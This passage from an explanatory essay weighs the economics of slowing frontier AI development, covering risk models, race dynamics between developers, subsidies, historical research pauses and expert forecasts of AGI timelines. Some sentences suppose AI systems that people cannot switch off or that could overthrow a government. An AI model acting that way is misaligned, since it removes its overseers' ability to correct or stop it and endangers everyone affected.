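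Estimates of the risk from causes other than AI are far below that. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports Ord's estimate that the chance of human extinction by 2100 is about one in six, with about 10 percentage points of it from AI. The remaining 7 points or so, spread over 80 years, come to less than 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, waiting a year reduces overall risk if it cuts a 10 per cent step risk by 0.1 percentage points.

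The real risk of waiting may be higher, because people would keep using and misusing existing AI systems. A rival might also build the dangerous system during the delay. But only risks that advanced AI would remove count against a delay. If advanced AI would not help prevent nuclear war, for example, postponing it does not make nuclear war more likely.

### The argument that faster is safer

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use state risk to argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. The hazard is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology A, and technology advances at speed v, the cumulative risk is

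X = ∫ (δ(A) / v) dA,

and the chance of survival is e^(−X). The speed is in the denominator because faster progress means less time at each level. Suppose technology spends 50 years at levels where the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year. This adds 0.05 to the cumulative risk. At twice the speed, the same levels take 25 years and add 0.025.

Wealth strengthens the effect because richer people gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they are willing to give up more for safety. The hazard may therefore rise at first and later fall, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulations, the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent, and a ten-year leap ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. If permanent stagnation kept the hazard at any level above zero, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

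For step risks, the answer depends on whether faster progress makes each advance more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the hazard rises with the speed of progress, v, raised to a power ζ. If safety policy doesn't change, the cumulative risk over a given stretch of technology is then proportional to v^(ζ − 1).

| ζ | Source of the danger | Cumulative risk at half the speed |
|---|---|---|
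| 0 | Time spent at each level of technology | Doubles |
| 1 | A fixed risk with each advance | Stays the same |
| 2 | Advances that become riskier when people hurry | Halves |

Supporters of pacing think frontier AI belongs in the bottom row, since a company that trains a new model every two months has less time to examine each one than a company that trains one every six. This is plausible, but nobody has estimated ζ for AI. Good safety policy can also favour speed if one precaution covers several advances at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses, for example, covers many laboratories. This advantage is smaller for an examination that evaluators must repeat for each AI model.

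Trammell and Aschenbrenner's general argument also concerns technological progress as a whole, whereas a limit on frontier AI slows one technology while others continue to advance. They acknowledge that favouring vaccines over the tools for engineering viruses may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research. In one of their own examples, safety measures improve as time passes, regardless of how fast technology advances, so accelerating the technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero. That case resembles safety research that has to proceed one experiment at a time.

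Optimism that greater wealth will make people safer depends on policymakers responding sensibly to danger. A commenter on an early draft objected in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that countries may spend money on dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, however rich they become. Another commenter suggested in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* spending a larger share of resources on safety while keeping the same rate of growth, which is what rewards for safety work try to achieve.

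In their revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) now conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. This is a strong argument against permanently halting technological progress, but a weak one against a one-year delay to a technology with a large step risk.

### Would China and less careful developers gain?

The most common objection is that rivals would use a slowdown to catch up. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they, and not authoritarian governments, shape its rules. Amodei rejects a pause partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first.

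If American companies are a year ahead and their rivals keep their present speed, the United States can delay by at most a year before it falls behind. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and therefore considers an agreement with China necessary.

Amodei would extend the lead by keeping export controls on advanced chips, while pursuing talks with China on safety. These aims may conflict. China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A proposal from the country that restricts China's access to chips is easy to interpret that way.

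Grace questions whether winning an AI race is worthwhile, since no government has a good reason to be the first to build a superintelligent system that would probably destroy its makers. Grace also notes that countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic engineering, even though these might make them more competitive and there is no explicit agreement against them. But the argument would persuade only leaders who believe the danger is real. A government that expects to control its AI will still see an advantage in winning.

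Within a country, public pressure for a voluntary slowdown most affects the companies that already care about safety, so it can help less careful ones get ahead. A law that binds every frontier developer avoids much of this problem.

The US government has already held back leading AI developers. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). But restricting individual models can let a less careful competitor get ahead while the government reviews them. Even a rule that treats all companies alike changes how they compete, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each company more resources can raise or lower the risk.

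### Unused computing power

A slowdown could also lead to a sudden jump. Companies under a cap on capability research would keep buying chips to serve customers. If the government then lifted the 15 per cent cap from the earlier example, each company could immediately go back to using 66 per cent of its compute for capability research, a 4.4-fold increase.

The company would still have to run the experiments it had missed, so it would not recover the lost time immediately. But it would run them much faster, leaving safety researchers less time to study each new generation of models. Grace lists the related objection that rapid progress now may make later progress smoother by using up improvements as they become available.

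A government can reduce the jump by lifting the cap gradually. If it let research's share of total compute grow by a tenth each month, the 4.4-fold increase would take about 16 months. This works if the slowdown ends as planned, but it offers little protection if a new government suddenly repeals the law or an international agreement collapses. Limiting chip production would avoid the stockpile, but it would leave hospitals and other customers with less AI.

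### Do limits protect the biggest companies?

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes up 2 per cent of a $1 billion budget but 20 per cent of a $100 million one. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, the use of regulation to serve the regulated companies.

Most current proposals exempt small developers for this reason. A limit on the frontier may help challengers, because it slows the leading companies while others catch up. The objection is more serious for a licensing system whose requirements newcomers struggle to meet, or for an agreement that the leading companies write themselves. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support.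 Abuse would be harder if the rules were public and officials could change them without the companies' consent.

### Lives and income lost to delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI produces cures, delaying it means more people will die before the cures arrive. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number at once, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4 per cent of everyone alive. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points.

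The effect on income is harder to value. In a 2024 paper that *The AI Dilemma* summarises for non-economists, Jones asks how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by a fraction g each year but carries a yearly extinction risk m. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. The best moment to switch it off is when

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = g / m.

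American surveys put the value of a year of life at about 6 times annual consumption today. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, so people should run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 times their annual consumption.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. With log utility, a fairly low level of risk aversion (a coefficient of 1), every doubling of consumption is equally valuable. People then run the AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. With a coefficient of 2, they stop after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4 per cent. With a coefficient of 3, they accept a risk of about 2 per cent.

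People tolerate much more risk if AI lengthens their lives. Suppose someone faces a 1 per cent chance of death each year and also discounts the future by 1 per cent a year. If AI halves the chance of death, the rest of that person's life becomes worth a third more, enough to justify a risk of up to 25 per cent of dying immediately. More income cannot have the same effect on someone who already has most of what money can provide.

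Growiec and Prettner calculate far lower limits. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year with an AI economy that grows at 30 per cent but carries a risk of immediate extinction. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the tolerable risk is 45 per cent with log utility, but only 0.28 per cent with a risk aversion of 1.5 and about 0.001 per cent with a risk aversion of 2.

The lower figures depend heavily on the value placed on life. They correspond to a present consumption of about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth roughly 430 times annual consumption, compared with 6 times in Jones's paper. With Jones's value in the same formula, the tolerable risk rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. The threshold is therefore much less certain than the tables suggest, though even 16 per cent is below many experts'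 estimates of the risk.

These calculations compare building advanced AI with never building it, whereas a year's delay gives up only a small part of the gain. Under the same growth and discount rates, with Jones's value of life and a 10 per cent risk of extinction when AI arrives, a year's delay is worthwhile with log utility if it cuts the risk by about 1.5 percentage points. With a risk aversion of 2, a cut of less than 0.1 points is enough, because a society that cautious would hardly want to build AI at a 10 per cent risk of extinction. The earlier example, a cut from 10 to 8 per cent, is large enough in both cases if the state risk is small. But the calculations leave out any gain in lifespan from AI, which would make a delay harder to justify.

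*The AI Dilemma* also extends Jones's model to a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk of running AI from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause raised welfare by up to 3.27 per cent in some cases with low risk aversion, but lowered it in most other cases. More cautious people would switch the AI off after a few years anyway, so the pause would do little to reduce their risk. That reasoning fails if people cannot switch a dangerous AI off, and this possibility is one of the main reasons for wanting a delay.

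### What happened in earlier slowdowns?

Scientists have deliberately delayed potentially dangerous research before. In 1974, leading American biologists called for a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference the following year, researchers agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules but to keep prohibiting certain experiments. They used the time to plan better containment, including bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. By 1978, researchers had engineered bacteria that made human insulin.

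The moratorium shows that a short pause need not seriously damage a field. It is weaker evidence that pausing prevented harm, since the dangers turned out to be smaller than the biologists had feared and officials soon relaxed the rules. It was also easier to arrange than a pause on AI would be, because relatively few laboratories could do the experiments and no company was earning billions of dollars from them.

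The US government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, when it stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after creating a process for reviewing such proposals. Supporters of AI pacing hope to use a delay in the same way, to build institutions. But the pause covered only federal funding, so laboratories with other money or in other countries could continue, and nobody knows whether it prevented an accident.

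Excessive caution can last much longer than anyone intended. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, as Grace notes. A vaccine might have failed anyway, but the ban kept researchers from finding out. A limit on AI would be less likely to outlast its purpose if it had an expiry date and legislators had to review new evidence before renewing it.

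These cases show that governments and scientists can slow research down, sometimes for years. They provide little evidence about how much safer a slowdown would make AI, because none involved a technology that could speed up its own development.

### Those who want to stop

Some critics think pacing is far too weak. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research for the first 14 days after training it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström wants to stop the car, and likens Anthropic's promise to slowing to 85. Even if AI needed six more generations to become extremely dangerous, a 14-day delay for each would add only 12 weeks.

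The effect is even smaller in Lifland's model. If the 14-day wait were kept up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also postponed a training run. Lifland estimates that this six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for all frontier developers would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. All these estimates are highly uncertain.

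Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Others want a longer halt. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

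Amodei replies that AI's benefits are too great to give up and that people can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and Lifland disagree largely about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to aligning superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help.

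## How does each policy work when developers are racing each other?

The effect of a grant or a delay depends partly on how rival developers react. Researchers can't rerun an AI race under different policies, so they mostly study these reactions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Careful and careless developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two developers competing for a large prize. In each round, each developer either takes or skips safety precautions. Precautions take time and money, so a careless developer advances s times as fast as a careful one. If a careless developer wins, there is a probability p that a disaster wipes out all its gains.

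When the prize is near enough to be worth far more than the income developers earn along the way, only speed and risk matter. The table shows a developer's average gain per round, scaled so that the whole prize is worth 1 per round at the careful speed.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Careless developer | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

Two careful developers do better than two careless ones if 1 > s(1 − p), which means that

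p > 1 − 1/s.

But developers in the model don't choose as a group. They copy whichever approach has earned more. If half of them are careful and half careless, carelessness earns more whenever s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2 > 1/2, or

p < 1 − 1/(3s).

Suppose carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, careless development is better for the group, and developers choose it. Above 78 per cent, they choose precautions, which are also better for the group. Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers choose carelessness although precautions are better for the group. At a risk of 60 per cent, for example, two careful developers get 0.5 each, and two careless ones get only 0.3 each. Yet each developer gains by being careless whatever its rival does: it gets 0.6 instead of 0.5 against a careful rival, and 0.3 instead of nothing against a careless one.

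The lower boundary depends on the assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer who caused it, which is hard to accept for advanced AI. If a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to nine times the value of the prize, careless development would be worse for society at any risk above about 3 per cent. The developers' incentives would stay the same, so the conflict would extend from about 3 to 78 per cent.

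### Slowing the careless or helping the careful

In the model, a careful developer can punish a careless rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Punishing also slows the punisher. If each developer's speed falls by 0.75, which is half of the careless developer's speed, the upper boundary of the conflict drops from 78 to about 67 per cent. If the punishment stops the rival completely, the boundary drops to 33 per cent and the conflict disappears, even though the punisher stops too.

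A careful developer can instead reward another careful one by sharing knowledge or staff. If this adds b to the recipient's speed and takes a from the giver's, developers who give rewards have the advantage over careless ones when

p > 1 − (1 + b − a)/(3s).

A reward that slows the giver by 1.5 and speeds up the recipient by 3 lowers the boundary to 44 per cent. A reward that slows the giver as much as it speeds up the recipient has no effect, but an equally inefficient punishment still works. Han and colleagues find that where interests conflict, punishment usually reduces carelessness at least as much as rewards do. Rewards reduce it more only when they are large and add much more speed than they take away.

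When the risk is low, punishment can make the group worse off. If punishing leaves the punisher faster than its target, careful developers take over even where the group would gain from speed. At a risk of 10 per cent, two careless developers get 0.675 each and two careful ones 0.5, so the group gives up about a quarter of its possible gains. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards do not have this effect in their model, so they consider rewards safer while the level of risk is unclear. If a high risk is evident early, as with new aircraft or medical products, they think punishment may work better.

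That advice depends on who bears the harm. With the losses to outsiders in the earlier example, a careless race with a 10 per cent risk would be worth nothing to society, and the supposed over-regulation would be the right outcome.

Rewards are harmless when risk is low, partly because developers stop giving them. A careful developer who accepts rewards without giving any does better than one who gives them, so the givers become rare. Careless developers then overtake the careful ones who remain. A government could keep paying rewards for as long as it had the money. This would not slow the field, but the government might spend a lot on precautions that were not worth the money.

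The model matches public policy only in part. Its rewards and punishments come from other developers and change a developer's speed. The nearest public equivalent of its reward is a privilege that lets careful companies move faster, such as the quicker security clearances that Arbel proposes. A grant for research on interpreting AI systems differs from this reward because it is meant to lower the risk itself. The model's punishment slows only careless developers, unlike most of the limits under discussion. A cap that halved everyone's speed would leave s and both boundaries unchanged.

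Fines may also be weak. Han and colleagues get the same results when careless developers risk being caught and losing a round's earnings, because those earnings are tiny compared with the prize. A fine based on current revenue could fail for the same reason if a company expects to dominate a much larger market later.

### Racing or pacing

Han's model has no safety research that could catch up during a delay. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds it. In its model, two companies choose their development speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. A safety level rises at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed, whatever the companies do. Development is safe while the more advanced company stays at or below that level. If it goes above, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

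A company's profit grows at the rate α while it develops at full speed and shrinks at the rate β while its rival does, with α larger than β. In the simplest version, the hazard is the same however far above the safety level the companies go. Two cutoffs then decide what happens:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α.

The factor 1 − g is how much faster a racing company develops than one that keeps pace with safety. If both race, the extra development raises each company's profit at the rate α − β. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, this extra growth outweighs the danger for them, so they race. Above the upper cutoff, a company gains by slowing down at least briefly even if its rival never does, so the two will not race forever.

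Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither company can do better by changing its behaviour alone, though each would prefer that both paced. To illustrate how much depends on the speed of safety progress, we can use invented numbers in which α is 60 per cent a year, β 40 per cent and the hazard 8 per cent.

| Speed of safety progress (share of maximum speed) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Outcome |
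|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 30% | Racing |
| 80% | 4% | 12% | Racing or pacing |
| 90% | 2% | 6% | Pacing |

Paying for safety research can therefore make pacing possible where it wasn't before. In the top row, the companies would race even if they could sign a binding contract with each other, because racing is more profitable for both. They accept an 8 per cent yearly chance of disaster because they count only their own lost profits. In that case, the government would need to impose a limit or find a way to speed up safety research.

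In the middle row, a government might only have to help the companies coordinate. Once both are pacing, the threat that the other will start racing can be enough to keep each one pacing. But one company usually cannot start this alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, then has to race again once the rival catches up. It earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout.

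Faster safety progress always makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, but it does not always remove the racing equilibrium. The result in the bottom row of the table depends on the danger jumping to 8 per cent as soon as the companies pass the safety level. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above that level. If the danger rises slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as the companies can. The companies then exceed the safety level only gradually, so the danger from racing shrinks along with the profit from it.

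With the same profit rates and a discount rate of 25 per cent a year, this happens whenever the hazard rises by less than 3 percentage points for each year's worth of full-speed development above the safety level. Then no achievable amount of safety funding would guarantee an end to the race, because the companies could still get stuck in it after pacing had become better for both.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a company can hide its progress for six months before it has to release a model, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. If the company stops pacing, it will have a lead of three months of full-speed work by the time its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that between the cutoffs, pacing can survive only if the delay before discovery is short enough. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, which is a reason to want them even where no law limits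 speed.

The companies in this model always know the safety level, but no real developer does. If each company has its own estimate, one may think it is pacing while the other thinks its rival is cheating. The model also assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whether the companies race or pause. This understates the benefit of a pause if pausing frees chips for safety work, and overstates it if researchers need the newest models to make progress.

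### How much faster does a race go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. In its model, three companies pass through a takeoff, the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stand to gain.

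A company will accept another month's delay only if the month removes enough danger. In a race, the required reduction in cumulative hazard is

N × r + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, and r is their monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. If N is 3, r is 0.25 per cent, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5, each company demands a reduction of 8.3 percentage points per month of delay. A rule that binds all three requires a reduction of only r, or 0.25 points per month, because no company loses ground to a rival.

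| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| They race with five times as much compute for safety research | 75% | 54% |
| One company nearly stops, the others respond | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Each company counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
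| Common rule that delays the end of takeoff by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no maximum delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The race takes 18 months and the common rule without a maximum delay takes 69 months. That rule is close to a ban on capability research for almost six years, so its 6 per cent risk is a poor guide to the milder limits governments are considering. The version with a one-year delay is a better guide, and it still leaves a 47 per cent risk.

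Rewards for safety work reduce the risk in Gan's model, but the companies cancel part of the reduction by racing faster. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the companies kept their old speed. Instead, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, which brings the risk back up to 66 per cent. In other cases with more productive research, racing faster cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction.

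This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that better safety research favours pacing, but the two models assume the research does different things. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it raises the level below which AI is completely safe, so a company that waits can keep developing without danger. In Gan's, it makes AI less dangerous at every level, so another month of waiting removes less danger than before. Safety work on real systems probably does some of both, and nobody knows the proportions. Even in Gan's model, the benefit of the research outweighs the harm from the extra speed.

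The model's numbers are illustrative. The 75 per cent risk is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend half of their compute on capability research. The finding that competition for the prize accounts for most of the extra speed therefore partly results from these choices, and it weakens when the risk is lower. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and competition for the prize accounts for less than half of the difference on average. The model also leaves out the income that companies earn from customers during takeoff. That income might make them less willing to use chips for research.

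Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits, but sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, the accord may make development safer but doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from moving fast as it did before.

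Publication could do more than audits. If every company immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each would choose the same pace as under the common rule. This supports the publication requirements in the AI Futures Project's plans. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

### More companies, more speed

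In Gan's model, two companies would run a 53 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, and four would run an 81 per cent risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a race with more companies is more dangerous. In their model, companies divide a limited supply of resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger fraction into speed when more companies share the same total.

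Beyond a certain number of companies, the race continues even though each company expects that reaching its goal would leave it worse off. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always bring advanced AI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of companies is above or below that threshold. Below it, companies may use the resources to work on both safety and speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work.

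A tax on compute could therefore backfire in a market with few companies, and a subsidy could do the same in a market with many. The economists suggest limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. They also see merit in a government project that puts safety before speed, because it could lead private developers to be more careful. Such policies would concentrate a great deal of power in a few organisations, a danger the model leaves out.

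The models differ on how rivals respond when one company promises to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals also slow down if the promise is credible. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one company can make the others go faster or slower, depending on how large the prize is compared with what they would earn without it. Even when one company nearly stops and the others respond by slowing down, the industry gets only 27 per cent of the safety benefit of a common rule.

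### Subsidies that backfire

Governments can also influence a race through the price of compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Higher performance can also make a system harder to keep safe, and θ is the percentage by which the odds of avoiding a disaster fall when performance rises by 1 per cent.

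If safety and performance respond equally well to compute, raising the price of compute for everyone makes the race safer only when θ is above 1. Suppose both improve with the square root of compute, and a company doubles the compute it uses for each. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16 per cent, so cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19 per cent, so a tax on compute would do harm.

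The effect of subsidising a single company depends on the size of the subsidy. A very large subsidy makes the race safe, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured company can focus on safety. A modest one can make the race more dangerous if it leads the recipient to invest more in performance or the rival to cut corners to keep up. In one set of examples, where the government can halve the price of compute for one of two companies, subsidising neither is the safest policy when θ is high enough.

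Subsidising the more responsible company does not reliably improve safety. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a company that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rival often lowers overall safety. If the company is much more worried, the subsidy usually helps, at least when only the winner can cause a disaster. A government that sees a small difference in safety culture between two leading developers therefore has little reason to give the more careful one cheaper chips.

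These subsidies lower the price of all compute, including what a company uses for performance, so they are a poor model of a grant that pays only for safety research. Companies can reduce this difference, though, by moving their own chips from safety to performance when they receive the grant. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. The benefit of a very large subsidy also depends on the assumption that performance is valuable only for winning the race. A better AI model attracts more customers even when its developer has no rival, so a subsidised monopolist would probably keep improving performance.

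### Weak rules that backfire

A safety rule can have a similar effect if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical use. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

In a simple case with an equal split, each company contributes 0.25 units of safety without regulation, for a total of 0.5. Suppose the government requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. The developer knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall, so it contributes nothing, and the product ends up slightly less safe than before. A lower requirement of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter.

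Rules for both companies can prevent this. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, the product becomes twice as safe and each company's profit rises by a third. Both companies would have liked to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do its part. A company that asks for regulation may therefore want a rule that binds its partners, just as a company in a race may want one that binds its rivals.

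The developer and specialist in the model are partners, so it shows nothing about rivals racing each other. It also covers safety standards but not the speed of development. Its good outcome depends on customers paying for extra safety, which is unlikely when the danger is a catastrophe. The warning about shifting responsibility applies more widely, including to a law that regulates hospitals and banks that use AI but not the developers of the underlying models.

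### An experiment with human players

All these models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar race. They paired participants online and asked each to run a technology company. In every round, a safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. An unsafe choice also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

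The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, or 50 if the two were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of its choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
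|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

People chose the unsafe option more than half the time, even when it was much worse for both players. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always chose the unsafe option could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 if both always chose the safe one. In Han's earlier model, a risk that high is enough to make developers choose safety. The experiment's rules differ somewhat, but safe play should still have had the advantage.

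The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. People facing a 90 per cent maximum risk were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and how willing people were to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race. The group with a 10 per cent risk chose the unsafe option somewhat more often, but the researchers added this group later and it contained far more South Africans, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

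The rival's previous move best predicted an unsafe choice. The odds that a participant would play unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe as after the rival had played safe. This result fits Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which restraint and racing can each sustain themselves. It fits Han's model less well, because adding developers who copy their rival's last move made no difference in that model.

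The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, is weaker. After a round in which both participants had played safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each participant's first move. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The researchers also had not planned the analyses behind the findings about rivals and race position in advance, so another experiment needs to confirm those findings.

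A person playing for £2 may respond to danger very differently from a company with lawyers, a board and billions of dollars at stake. Participants also had only about nine rounds to learn the game, and a setback hurt only the player. Still, raising the personal penalty from 60 to 90 per cent had no visible effect, while the rival's behaviour seemed to matter a lot. If companies react similarly, a rule that changes what all of them do would work better than a heavier penalty for each one's own accidents. The experiment offered no reward for safe choices and no way to agree on a slower race, so it tested neither policy directly. Fernández Domingos and Han would like future experiments to try coordinated slowdowns, among other changes.

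## How should uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive affect the choice?

Forecasts of when AI will match human experts differ by more than twenty years, even among people who study the question closely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), the AI Futures Project predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would then rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, sees a one in three chance that within a year AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

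Larger groups of experts expect a longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100. If AGI does arrive before then, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. These figures imply an overall chance of AGI of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

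Part of the gap comes from definitions. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms very good professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. A company could automate its own AI research long before AI met that standard.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI research will speed itself up. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a more than 50 per cent chance that AI will outperform every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks that automated researchers will quickly remove AI's remaining weaknesses. Erdil doubts that better AI can keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data.

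Forecasts can also change quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly moved. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Even in the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model, the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent.

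Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts underestimated progress and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) underestimated it even more. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

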